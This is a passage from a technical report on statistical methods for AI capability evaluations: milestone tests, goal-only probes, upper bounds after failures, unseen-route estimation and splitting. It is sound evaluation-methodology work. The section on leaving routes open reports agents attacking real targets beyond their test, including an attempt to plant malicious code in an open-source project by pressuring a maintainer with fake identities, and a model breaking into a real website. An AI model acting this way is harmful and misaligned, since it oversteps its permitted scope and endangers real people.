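Multiplying the percentages gives 18/41, or 44%, because each fraction's numerator cancels with the next one's denominator. The counts always cancel this way when the rates come from the same runs and every success at one tier also passed the tier below. The product then adds no information beyond the count of final successes. It can't be used to detect a missing route, and it doesn't have the lower variance of a chained estimate. The 44% is the share of bugs solved at least once in three attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower.

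The counts are safer to use than Lee and Brumley's description of them. They write that Mythos Preview's rate of getting from inside the sandbox to outside it was essentially 1. But that rate covers only the 21 bugs on which it got outside, so it had to be 1. Of the 35 bugs on which it controlled memory inside the sandbox, it got outside on 21, or 60%. Counting individual attempts, it did so in 41 of 99. An evaluator who used 100% instead of 60% would get an overall rate of 73%, when the actual rate was 44%.

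These complete runs weren't goal-only, because the prompt lists the capabilities and the agent can ask the grader which ones it has achieved. According to the prompt, though, the agent doesn't need every lower capability before trying for a higher one.

Lee and Brumley also repeated the runs with added coaching. The software reminded the agent to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, prompted it to consolidate its progress when three-quarters of the budget was gone, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, although technical failures also ended about three times as many of its coached runs early. Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 27 bugs, up from 21, but took full control on 16, down from 18.

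Coaching during the milestone tests could therefore make a chained estimate too high for one model and too low for another. Evaluators can't correct for it by applying the same adjustment to every model.

Complete runs also provide little evidence about the later steps. In the uncoached runs, GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on only two bugs and took control of the program on one of them, so its 50% success rate on the last step is based on two cases. Shao and colleagues had the same problem with one of their security tasks, where agents rarely reached the branch needed for the comparison.

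*HospitalBench* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of hospital chores, gives an even smaller example. All fifteen runs, by three models, passed the first of five sub-tasks. Eight passed the second, four the third, and two both the fourth and fifth. The success rate on the last sub-task is 100%, but only two runs reached it, so the true rate could be below 20%. The runs also covered different chores, so the later rates may partly reflect which chores the remaining runs covered.

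### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no published replication of the Højmark experiment on newer models. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues still cited only that experiment for the finding that chained estimates can be too low. The error could be larger or smaller for newer models. They may know more ways to reach a goal, but they may also be better at following instructions to submit each milestone, which would remove some of the apparent off-path successes.

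The closest thing to a replication is *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 57 scientific imaging tasks, such as reconstructing a medical scan from raw measurements. It tested the parts of each task separately as well as the whole. In the planning test, experts judged the model's plan. In the coding test, the model received a reference plan and had to write each function in the program. In the end-to-end test, the model had to produce a sufficiently accurate image from the data.

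They give a full breakdown for Claude-4.6-Opus:

| Result on the separate tests | Tasks | End-to-end successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan and all code passed | 7 | 5 |
| Only the plan passed | 22 | 8 |
| Only the code passed | 6 | 1 |
| Neither passed | 22 | 3 |

The model passed both separate tests on 7 of the 57 tasks, or 12%, but succeeded end to end on 17, or 30%. An evaluator who assumed that passing both was necessary would have estimated the overall success rate at 12% or less. Twelve of the 17 successes were on tasks where the plan or some of the code had failed.

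This is weaker evidence of other routes than it first appears. The tests were separate attempts, so the model may have written a good plan the second time after failing the first. In the end-to-end test, it could also see error messages and revise the whole program up to five times. The coding test was also stricter because it compared each function's output with that of a reference program. Across all the models, the most common coding failure was mathematically consistent code that used a different sign, scale or other convention from the reference. Some of these differences spoil the final image, but others may not matter if the rest of the program uses the same convention.

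In at least one case, though, the model succeeded by a different method. The task was to reconstruct a changing image of a black hole, and the instructions hinted at a method that models how the image moves between frames. Claude-4.6-Opus instead treated the image as almost still, with random changes from frame to frame. The experts graded its plan as a fail, but the reconstruction passed because the test images moved slowly and smoothly. The method is a valid alternative if the estimate is about slowly changing images, but it may not work on faster ones.

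The opposite error appears in the seven tasks where Claude-4.6-Opus passed both separate tests, because it still failed two of those tasks end to end. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to putting the program together, which requires keeping data formats and variable names consistent across several files. Neither separate test covered that work, so milestones based on them would have left out a necessary step.

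## What it means when no goal-only run succeeds

If no run in a probe reaches the goal, the evaluators have no successful transcripts to read and no success rate to compare with the chained estimate. The result still limits how high the true success rate is likely to be, but after 20 or even 100 runs, that limit is usually far above the chained estimate.

### The upper bound after n failures

If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound, evaluators choose a small probability α, usually 5%, and rule out every value of p that would make n failures less likely than α. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so

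upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 5%, this is a 95% confidence bound. If the true rate were above it, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%. The bound is therefore about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
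| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures on AISI's corporate network range are compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in four. Lowering that upper bound to 1/2,700, the figure Google DeepMind reported for "Implement paper" after 40 failed milestone tests, would take about 8,090 failed full runs.

### Adding the two bounds

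The two kinds of evidence can be combined, since milestone tests cover the expected route and goal-only runs cover every other route. Suppose the chained estimate puts an upper bound of 1/2,700 on the chance of success by the expected route, and 20 goal-only runs all fail. To be 95% confident that both bounds hold, evaluators can set each at 97.5% confidence, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%. At 97.5% confidence, 20 failures give an upper bound of 16.8% on success by other routes. Adding 1/2,700, or 0.04%, gives a total of about 17%.

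The null result alone gives a bound of 13.9% on success by any route, so adding the milestone tests has made the bound slightly worse. No 95% bound based only on the milestone tests and the goal-only runs can be lower than 13.9%. An agent that can never complete the expected route but reaches the goal some other way in 13.9% of runs would fail every milestone test, and it would have a 5% chance of failing all 20 goal-only runs.

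A figure as small as 1/2,700 applies to the full task only if no other route exists, and 20 failed runs can't show that. Evaluators need another reason to believe there is only one route, such as the nature of the task. A single route is more plausible for creating a Bitcoin wallet than for breaking into a company's network.

A null result often makes an unlisted route only slightly less plausible. In the earlier example, one success in 20 runs raised the evaluators' estimate of the chance that there is a route that works one time in 20 from 5% to at least 82%. Twenty failures lower it only to about 1.9%. That remaining chance still adds about 1 in 1,070 to the expected success rate, which is 2.5 times the chained bound. If the suspected route works only one time in 200, twenty failures lower the 5% only to 4.6%.

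### A shortcut that works once in 200 attempts

Small probes are good at finding common shortcuts and poor at finding rare ones. This table gives the chance that every run in a probe misses a route:

| How often the route works | 20 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 | 1.2% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |

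In the Højmark experiment, a third of the full runs on scavenger hunt got the right answer without passing in-order grading, so a probe of 20 runs would almost certainly have included at least one. On agent script, only two runs in 100 did this, and a probe of 20 would have included none about two times in three.

A route that works once in 200 attempts is worrying because twenty runs will probably miss it, while an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

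Evaluators would need about 300,000 runs, all failures, to show that 1,000 attempts are safe, meaning that the chance of any success among them is at most 1%. This requires a success rate of about 1 in 100,000 or less per attempt, and the number of runs follows from the rule of three. Other ways of searching for rare routes to success take less effort, but finding nothing with them doesn't give a bound of this kind.

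### What forty failed milestone tests can certify

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study the same question for milestone tests, asking how many attempts an agent can make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed a chosen limit, given that every test has failed. In their model, the agent must pass a fixed list of milestones in order, and each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. Success moves the agent to the next milestone, while failure sends it back to the start or to its last checkpoint, depending on how much progress the task lets it keep.

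The agent may remember earlier attempts, change its approach and take advice from a user. But the transport assumption must hold regardless of what has happened so far, and the agent can't skip milestones or use other routes.

They apply this model to the 40 failed tests across the four milestones of "Implement paper", and set the limit at a 1% chance of completion, with 97.5% confidence. If every failure erases all progress, the agent has to pass four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can end in B − 3 places, so

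chance of completion ≤ (B − 3) × p₁p₂p₃p₄

where each p is the success rate at one milestone. The 40 failures limit how large this product can be. It is largest when the four rates are equal, and the highest equal rate that the failures don't rule out satisfies (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 1/40, which gives p = 8.8%. The product is then about 1 in 16,600, and the formula certifies up to 169 attempts. It overstates the risk slightly, and a computer-assisted proof raises the figure to 185.

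If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. The same 40 test results then certify only 10 attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also vary the number of milestones and tests. For simplicity, the third column uses only the formula, without the computer search:

| Milestones | Failed tests at each | Attempts certified if failure erases all progress | Attempts certified if progress is kept |
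| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Going from four milestones to six takes only 20 more failed tests, but on tasks where failure erases all progress, the two extra milestones multiply the number of certified attempts by about 1,300. A long list of milestones can therefore make the result look much stronger, even if the agent could skip some of them.

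Suppose the agent has the shortcut that works once in 200 full runs. If we count full runs rather than tries at single milestones, the 40 failures give an upper bound of 1% on the chance of at least one success in 166 runs. With the shortcut, the real chance is about 56%.

The calculation is also much weaker if we assume nothing about how success at one milestone is linked to success at the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Bishop and Povyakalo on a problem with the same mathematical form, that of systems that fail only when every component fails. With no limit on how the component failures are linked, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system. Forty failed milestone tests would then support an upper bound of about 9% on the chance that a full run succeeds, roughly what 40 failed full runs would give.

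Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say their reanalysis is conditional on the model, and list other routes and shared causes among the ways it could be wrong. Nobody has shown that the model describes this task, so the 185 and the 10 are best read as showing how much the answer depends on how far a failure sets the agent back.

### When the runs are not independent

The bound for goal-only runs doesn't depend on a list of milestones, but it assumes that the runs are independent, and a hidden cause that affects all of them can break this assumption. Suppose the evaluators generate one simulated company network at random and run the agent on it 20 times. Half of all such networks contain an unprotected backup, and the agent finds the backup half the time when there is one, so its average success rate across networks is 25%. If each run had its own network, all 20 would fail only 0.3% of the time.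 On one shared network, they all fail at least 50% of the time, and the evaluators would then report an upper bound of 13.9%.

Using a single prompt causes the same problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise between repeated attempts at one task from the differences between tasks. With N attempts at each of M tasks, the variance of the average success rate is

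τ²/M + v/(MN)

where τ² is the variance of the true success rate across tasks and v is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. Different wordings of a prompt can play the part of different tasks here, and an evaluator who uses one wording has M = 1.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs with one of ten prompt wordings and never with the other nine, so its average success rate is 1%. If the evaluators pick one wording at random and use it for 100 runs, they have a 90% chance of seeing no success. If they pick a wording at random for each run, the chance falls to 37%. An attacker who can try different wordings will settle on the one that works, so the relevant success rate may be 10% rather than 1%.

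Published zeros can be hard to interpret because developers count attempts and successes differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report them. One OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counts the tasks solved in at least one of 30 attempts. A Gemini report uses between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge, depending on its complexity. A 0% reported without a denominator might not mean zero successes, because the developer may have rounded it.

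The upper bound on an agent's success rate depends heavily on whether we count runs or tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks 30 times each and fails every time. If we treat these as 300 independent runs, the upper bound is 1%. But if we want to know what share of similar tasks the agent could solve within 30 attempts, the sample size is ten and the upper bound is 26%.

If evaluators reset the environment perfectly, their runs are independent, but a real attacker's attempts may not be, because the attacker can save a stolen password or a note about what failed. The success rate can then rise with each attempt, and a bound from runs that all started fresh doesn't cover later attempts. The difference between 185 certified attempts and 10 gives some idea of how much saved progress can matter.

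### Estimating unseen routes from routes seen once

When some runs do succeed, evaluators can estimate how often the agent would use a route that they haven't seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next run uses an unseen route ≈ s/n

where n is the number of runs and s is the number of routes that appeared exactly once.

Suppose 200 goal-only runs include 12 valid successes. Six used a reporting server, three used an unprotected backup, and the other three each used a route of its own. Then s = 3, and the estimate is 3/200, or 1.5%. This works because each run can be compared with the other 199, treating all the failures as one large group. In exactly three of the 200 comparisons, the run's route doesn't appear among the others.

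The observed success rate of 6% already estimates success by all routes, so the 1.5% shouldn't be added to it. The 1.5% is useful when the evaluators write new milestones for the five routes they found and calculate a new chained estimate, because it is roughly the combined success rate of the routes that estimate would still leave out.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the method to bugs that users report before a software release. The paper describes s/n as a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In its simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples.

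If no run succeeds, no successful route has appeared once, so the estimate is zero. It is zero whether there were 20 failures or 20,000, so it doesn't reflect how much testing the evaluators have done.

Software testers can put a limit on the chance of a failure they haven't yet seen by counting other behaviours. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for 12 hours. It generated 63.6 million inputs without a crash, but 447 paths through the code had each occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. Böhme counts a crash as a new kind of path, so a first crash can't be more likely than a new path. After 24 hours, the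 estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million.

Evaluators could also apply Good–Turing to failed runs by sorting them by the approach the agent took. If eight approaches each appear once in 20 failed runs, the estimated chance of a new approach on the next run is 8/20, or 40%. This is a much weaker limit on success than the 13.9% they already had. *NOVA* (2026), which studies AI systems that search for new discoveries, similarly notes that Good–Turing, when applied to all of a system's outputs, gives only an upper bound on the chance of a new valid one.

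The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers divide the approaches. It is 100% if they treat every transcript as a separate approach, and zero if they put all the failures in one group. People have to sort a probe's few dozen long transcripts by judgement, whereas a fuzzer applies a fixed rule millions of times.

Dependence between runs can make the estimate too low. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that Good–Turing can stay biased however large the sample grows if each observation depends strongly on the previous one. Its example is a process that tends to stay where it is. If each agent copied the route of the agent before it, few routes would appear exactly once, even if new ones kept turning up. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) proposes an estimator that had less bias than Good–Turing on every distribution tested, but it also uses what has already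 appeared in the sample.

Sudden progress is also hard to predict. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's tests, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3% because it builds on inputs that reach new code. An agent that gets past one obstacle may likewise find several new routes beyond it.

### How many routes agents find

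Few studies list the possible routes to a goal in advance and check which ones agents find. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) does this for ten text-based escape-room puzzles. Each puzzle has one or two stages, and each stage has four listed routes, except one that deliberately has three, for a total of 55. To remove a beehive, for example, the agent can put on protective clothing, calm the bees with smoke, work out an expert's phone number from a damaged flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree.

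Each agent had four attempts at each puzzle, and Park and colleagues blocked any route it had already used. They also tested the models with ReDNA, a scaffolding method that activates when the agent keeps failing with the same object. ReDNA prompts the model to suggest actions without seeing the goal or its earlier failures, then to choose between them when shown both.

| | Routes found with basic scaffolding | Routes found with ReDNA |
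| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 29 |
| People (average of four) | 44.75 | – |

These numbers show which routes an agent could find when the easier ones were closed, not how often it would choose them. The prompt also told agents that there might be several solutions. Only the routes in the catalogue counted, so the study can't show how often agents find a route that the designers missed. The sample was small, with ten puzzles and four graduate students, and none of the models is among the strongest now available.

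The same model found between 11 and 16 more routes with the ReDNA scaffolding than without it, so a model may still be able to find a route that never appears in a probe. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only about six routes on average when Park and colleagues repeated the test three times with more randomness in the models' choices.

The models often responded to a failure by trying another tool in the same way. In one puzzle, a crowd of zombies blocks a laboratory door. GPT-5.4 used a fire extinguisher, a solvent and a pistol directly on the crowd. With basic scaffolding, it never combined the solvent with a bottle and a strip of cloth to make a firebomb, but with ReDNA it did. Twenty failed runs of this kind would mostly test the same idea repeatedly.

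Different models also missed different routes. With basic scaffolding, the four models in the table together found 42 routes, compared with 30 for the best model alone. On the beehive puzzle, they together found all four routes, though no single model did. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick found only the protective clothing, Qwen3-235B found the clothing and the phone number, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found everything except the phone number.

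## What the runs cost and when they are worth making

Evaluators would need thousands of goal-only runs to put a low upper bound on the probability of a rare success, so they have to decide how much of a limited budget to spend on a probe. The cost has four parts.

| Cost | What makes it grow | Overlap with milestone tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | More runs, and more tokens per run | Little, because each method needs its own trials |
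| Environment set-up | More realism, and more routes left open | Large, though milestone tests also need prepared states |
| Transcript review | More successes, and more failures that people choose to read | Small, because a program can grade most milestone trials |
| Containment | More ways for the agent to reach the outside world | Partial, because a milestone trial can often use a narrower environment |

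Compute may be the smaller part of the cost of goal-only runs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so 100 runs would cost about $17,000, but AISI also spent five months building the range. If two people each spend three hours reviewing each transcript, 20 successful runs take 120 hours of work to review.

Compute makes up most of the cost when successes are rare. At $168 a run, the average compute cost per success is $560 at a 30% success rate, $16,800 at 1% and $1.68 million at 0.01%.

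### A few long runs or many short ones

Evaluators can save money by capping tokens per run, but then a failure may show only that the agent ran out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit answers repeatedly. When a conversation grew long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

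| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

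The comparison between benchmarks is uneven because the budget grew at least tenfold on the first two and less than twofold on the others. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's earlier results on hacking tasks. All ten models tested on a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. The threshold for improvement was low, since a gain of 0.3 percentage points from the last doubling of the token budget was enough to count. Even so, a failure at these limits doesn't establish what the model could do with more tokens.

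Suppose evaluators have a budget of a billion tokens, and an unlisted route works in 30% of long runs but always takes at least 30 million tokens. If they make 100 runs of 10 million tokens each, every run will fail. They will report an upper bound of 3%, which is correct only for runs of that length. Ten runs of 100 million tokens each would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off by comparing one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models answered questions without tools, ten short attempts raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts. There was no such comparison for hacking tasks, but these are probably more like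 FrontierMath, because the agent needs many steps to make progress.

It makes sense to set a probe's budget at the most a realistic attacker would spend on one attempt, and to save money by making fewer runs. Evaluators can then record how many tokens each success took and plot the success rate against the budget. The curve may not match the results of separate, shorter runs, because an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for an hour.

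Evaluators should also count how many failed runs used up their tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, 39% of the unsolved attempts on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other unsolved attempts ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, and more tokens alone would probably have helped these attempts less.

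### The cost of leaving routes open

Agents that can reach the outside world can also do damage there. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges, with internet access for the agents and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of the runs, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. The agents were trying to complete their assigned task.

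In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and AISI then contained the activity within about an hour.

GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the out-of-scope actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). These rates may not apply elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope, but similar behaviour also occurred without the mistake. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. As a rough guide for planning, at the overall rate of 8%, 20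 independent runs would have an 82% chance of including at least one with out-of-scope actions.

OpenAI (2026) adds that AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. It also describes an incident at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

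AISI says it is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It will require a reason for giving agents internet access, and it is searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions.

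Some of these controls will also block routes that a probe is meant to find. A real attacker could tamper with open-source software that the victim uses, but evaluators can't let an agent try this on a real project. They could build a copy of a code-sharing site with simulated maintainers, but this would add to the set-up cost, and the simulated maintainers might be easier or harder to fool than real ones. If evaluators block the route instead, the probe provides no evidence about it.

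### Logs, experts and easier tasks

Reviewing old logs is the cheapest way to look for unlisted routes, because evaluators have already paid for the runs. CAISI found its unintended solutions this way. Evaluators can also regrade old runs against a different goal condition if the logs record enough about the end state. However, the logs usually come from older models, and agents that had milestones in their prompts or only a few tools may not have tried many unlisted routes.

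Experts can list routes that work too rarely for a small probe to find. Evaluators can then write milestones and calculate a chained estimate for each route. If those estimates are accurate, the chance of success by at least one listed route is at most their sum. In the escape-room study, people found more routes on average than any model did. But experts can miss methods, as Højmark and colleagues did when an agent used marathons per hour as a unit.

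Evaluators can also make the task easier, for instance by weakening passwords or removing alarms, so that more runs succeed and reviewers can see which routes agents take. The evaluators then have to test those routes in the original environment, because the changes may have created some of them. The success rate on the easier task doesn't apply to the original.

### How multilevel splitting works

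Multilevel splitting saves compute by restarting runs from promising intermediate states. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) credits the idea to Kahn and Harris in 1951. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a simple version for computer networks, which would work like this for an agent:

1. Choose a progress score that is highest at the goal, and set a few levels between the start and the goal.
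2. Start M runs from scratch. When a run reaches the first level, save the state of the machines, the agent's conversation and its remaining tokens.
3. Start M new runs from the saved states, and save the ones that reach the second level.
4. Continue until the last level is the goal, then multiply the shares of runs that passed each stage.

Suppose evaluators make 100 runs at each of the three stages (M = 100), and 20, 15 and 10 of them pass. The estimate is 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.3%. With plain sampling, evaluators would need about 333 full runs on average to see one success.

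*Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) describes a version that chooses the levels as it goes, by repeatedly replacing the lowest-scoring runs with copies of better ones. *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) shows that an ideal version needs about ln(1/p) samples on average to produce one success, compared with 1/p for plain sampling. For a success rate p of 1 in 10,000, that is about nine samples instead of 10,000. The reduction would be much smaller for agents, because each new sample has to score higher than the one it replaces, which may take many runs.

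Splitting is much like a chained estimate that takes its prepared states from the agent's own runs. The main difference is that splitting can use any progress score, while a chained estimate uses the listed milestones. If evaluators base the score on those milestones, splitting will also concentrate runs on the expected route. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) assumes that identifiable intermediate states act as gateways to the rare event, which is very close to assuming that every milestone is necessary.

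A variant called weighted ensemble sampling can still count successes by unlisted routes. In 2024, Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting it to agents, and Liu, Didier and colleagues applied it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Suppose evaluators start 100 runs of the customer-records task, each with a weight of 0.01, and pause them partway. Five agents have logged in to the database server and 95 haven't. The evaluators continue 50 copies from each group and divide each group's total weight equally among its copies. Each copy from the first group gets 0.05/50 = 0.001, and each from the second gets 0.95/50 = 0.019.

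If five copies from the first group and one from the second reach the goal, the estimate is 5 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.019, or 2.4%. The one success from the second group accounts for most of that. If that agent never logged in, a chained estimate would have missed its success.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average no matter how evaluators group the runs, but a poor grouping makes individual estimates unreliable. Here, the second group shrank from 95 runs to 50, so a rare route that doesn't involve logging in has fewer chances to appear. Evaluators therefore need a progress score that doesn't assume one route.

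In one test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model would produce a toxic story from a given prompt, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. When they grouped partial stories at random, 91% of their estimates were zero. Grouping the stories by how toxic they were so far was less efficient than plain sampling, because the early text contained little sign of how the story would end. The most efficient grouping listed for that prompt used the model's internal representations at first and the toxicity score later, and roughly halved the number of samples needed.

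### The missing progress score for agents

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a good score is hard to find. The ideal score is the chance of eventually succeeding from the current state, which doesn't presume any route. But at the start of a run, that chance is the number evaluators want to estimate. A handmade score avoids this problem but requires detailed knowledge of how the event happens, as *SCARCE* (2026) points out.

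A learned score may be more promising. *Divergent Paths* (2026) predicts whether an agent will succeed from the history of its run and a few other runs of the same task with known outcomes. This method doesn't require a list of milestones, but it may not help much if all of those other runs failed.

No published work seems to use splitting to estimate an agent's success rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to prompts and responses. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) branches agent runs from shared intermediate states, but to train the agent. Splitting works best in a closed environment, because evaluators can save and restore a virtual machine but not the public internet.

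### Dividing 100 runs between milestones and a probe

Suppose a task has four equally hard milestones, a trial of one milestone costs a quarter of a full run, and the evaluators can afford the equivalent of 100 full runs. This ignores the cost of preparing states. A reasonable way to divide the budget depends on how likely they think success is:

| Expected success rate | Milestone trials | Goal-only runs | Standard error of the chained estimate | Chance that the probe finds a shortcut that works 1 time in 20 |
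| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | None | 100 | – | 99% |
| 1% | 50 at each milestone | 50 | 0.43 percentage points | 92% |
| 0.01% | 80 at each milestone | 20 | 0.007 percentage points | 64% |

When the success rate is 30%, full runs can replace the chain of milestone estimates. A hundred full runs measure the rate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Spending the whole budget on milestones would reduce the standard error only to 3.6 points, and the estimate would leave out routes to the goal that aren't on the milestone list.

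When the milestone-based estimate is a 1% success rate, fifty goal-only runs are too few to measure the rate well, but they can still check the estimate. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of the runs succeeds and only about a 1.4% chance that three or more do. Three or more successes would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate is too low.

When the milestone-based estimate of the success rate is 0.01%, goal-only runs can catch only common shortcuts around the milestones. Spending the whole budget on goal-only runs wouldn't confirm the estimate either, because 100 failures in 100 runs would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, which is 300 times the estimate.

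Evaluators don't know the success rate in advance, so they could start with 20 goal-only runs. At a true rate of 30%, about six would succeed, and the evaluators could continue with full runs. At 1%, there is an 82% chance that none would succeed, in which case the evaluators could switch to milestones. The first 20 runs would still count towards the probe.

Goal-only runs deserve priority in the budget when a developer wants to put an upper limit on the total risk, because milestone tests can't do that unless the list of routes is complete. They can also prevent a large error for little money. At $168 a run, 20 runs cost about $3,400 and could reveal a shortcut that works one time in five, which would make an estimate of 0.01% too low by a factor of 2,000.

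Milestone tests are a better use of the evaluation budget when only one route is plausible, or when evaluators want early warning of progress. Suppose a new model succeeds at each of four milestones 20% of the time, up from 10% for its predecessor. The full-task success rate rises from 0.01% to 0.16%, but there is still a 97% chance that 20 full runs would all fail. Fifty trials at each milestone would very probably reveal the improvement. Silent checkpoints in the full runs would provide some of the same information, but few runs would reach the later milestones.

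For most open-ended tasks, a small goal-only probe therefore seems worth running even when milestone tests use most of the budget. It might not be if evaluators can't make the test realistic while preventing agents from acting against real people.

### What an inability argument should report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of token budgets and describing how the test allowed agents to use them. A developer that uses a probe in an inability argument should also report how many runs succeeded by each kind of route and how much success the failures leave possible. For the theft of customer records, the report might contain these entries:

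| What to report | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Goal and starting point | Copy the records out of the network, starting outside it with no login details |
| Number of runs | 100 planned, 98 completed, two stopped by server failures |
| Budget | Up to 50 million tokens per run, which 30 of the failed runs used up |
| Prompt and tools | The full prompt, and the same tools as in the milestone tests |
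| Routes closed for containment | Anything involving the public internet, including attacks on suppliers |
| Successes by class | Expected route: 0; valid alternative route: 0; test artefact: 2; disputed: 0 |
| 95% upper bound on valid success | 3.1% without the two artefact runs, or 6.3% counting them as valid successes |

The bound covers success by every route left open in the test, including unlisted ones. It applies only to this prompt, budget and environment. If the developer also reports a chained estimate of 0.01%, the developer should explain why no other route is plausible, since even the lower of the two bounds is 310 times that estimate.
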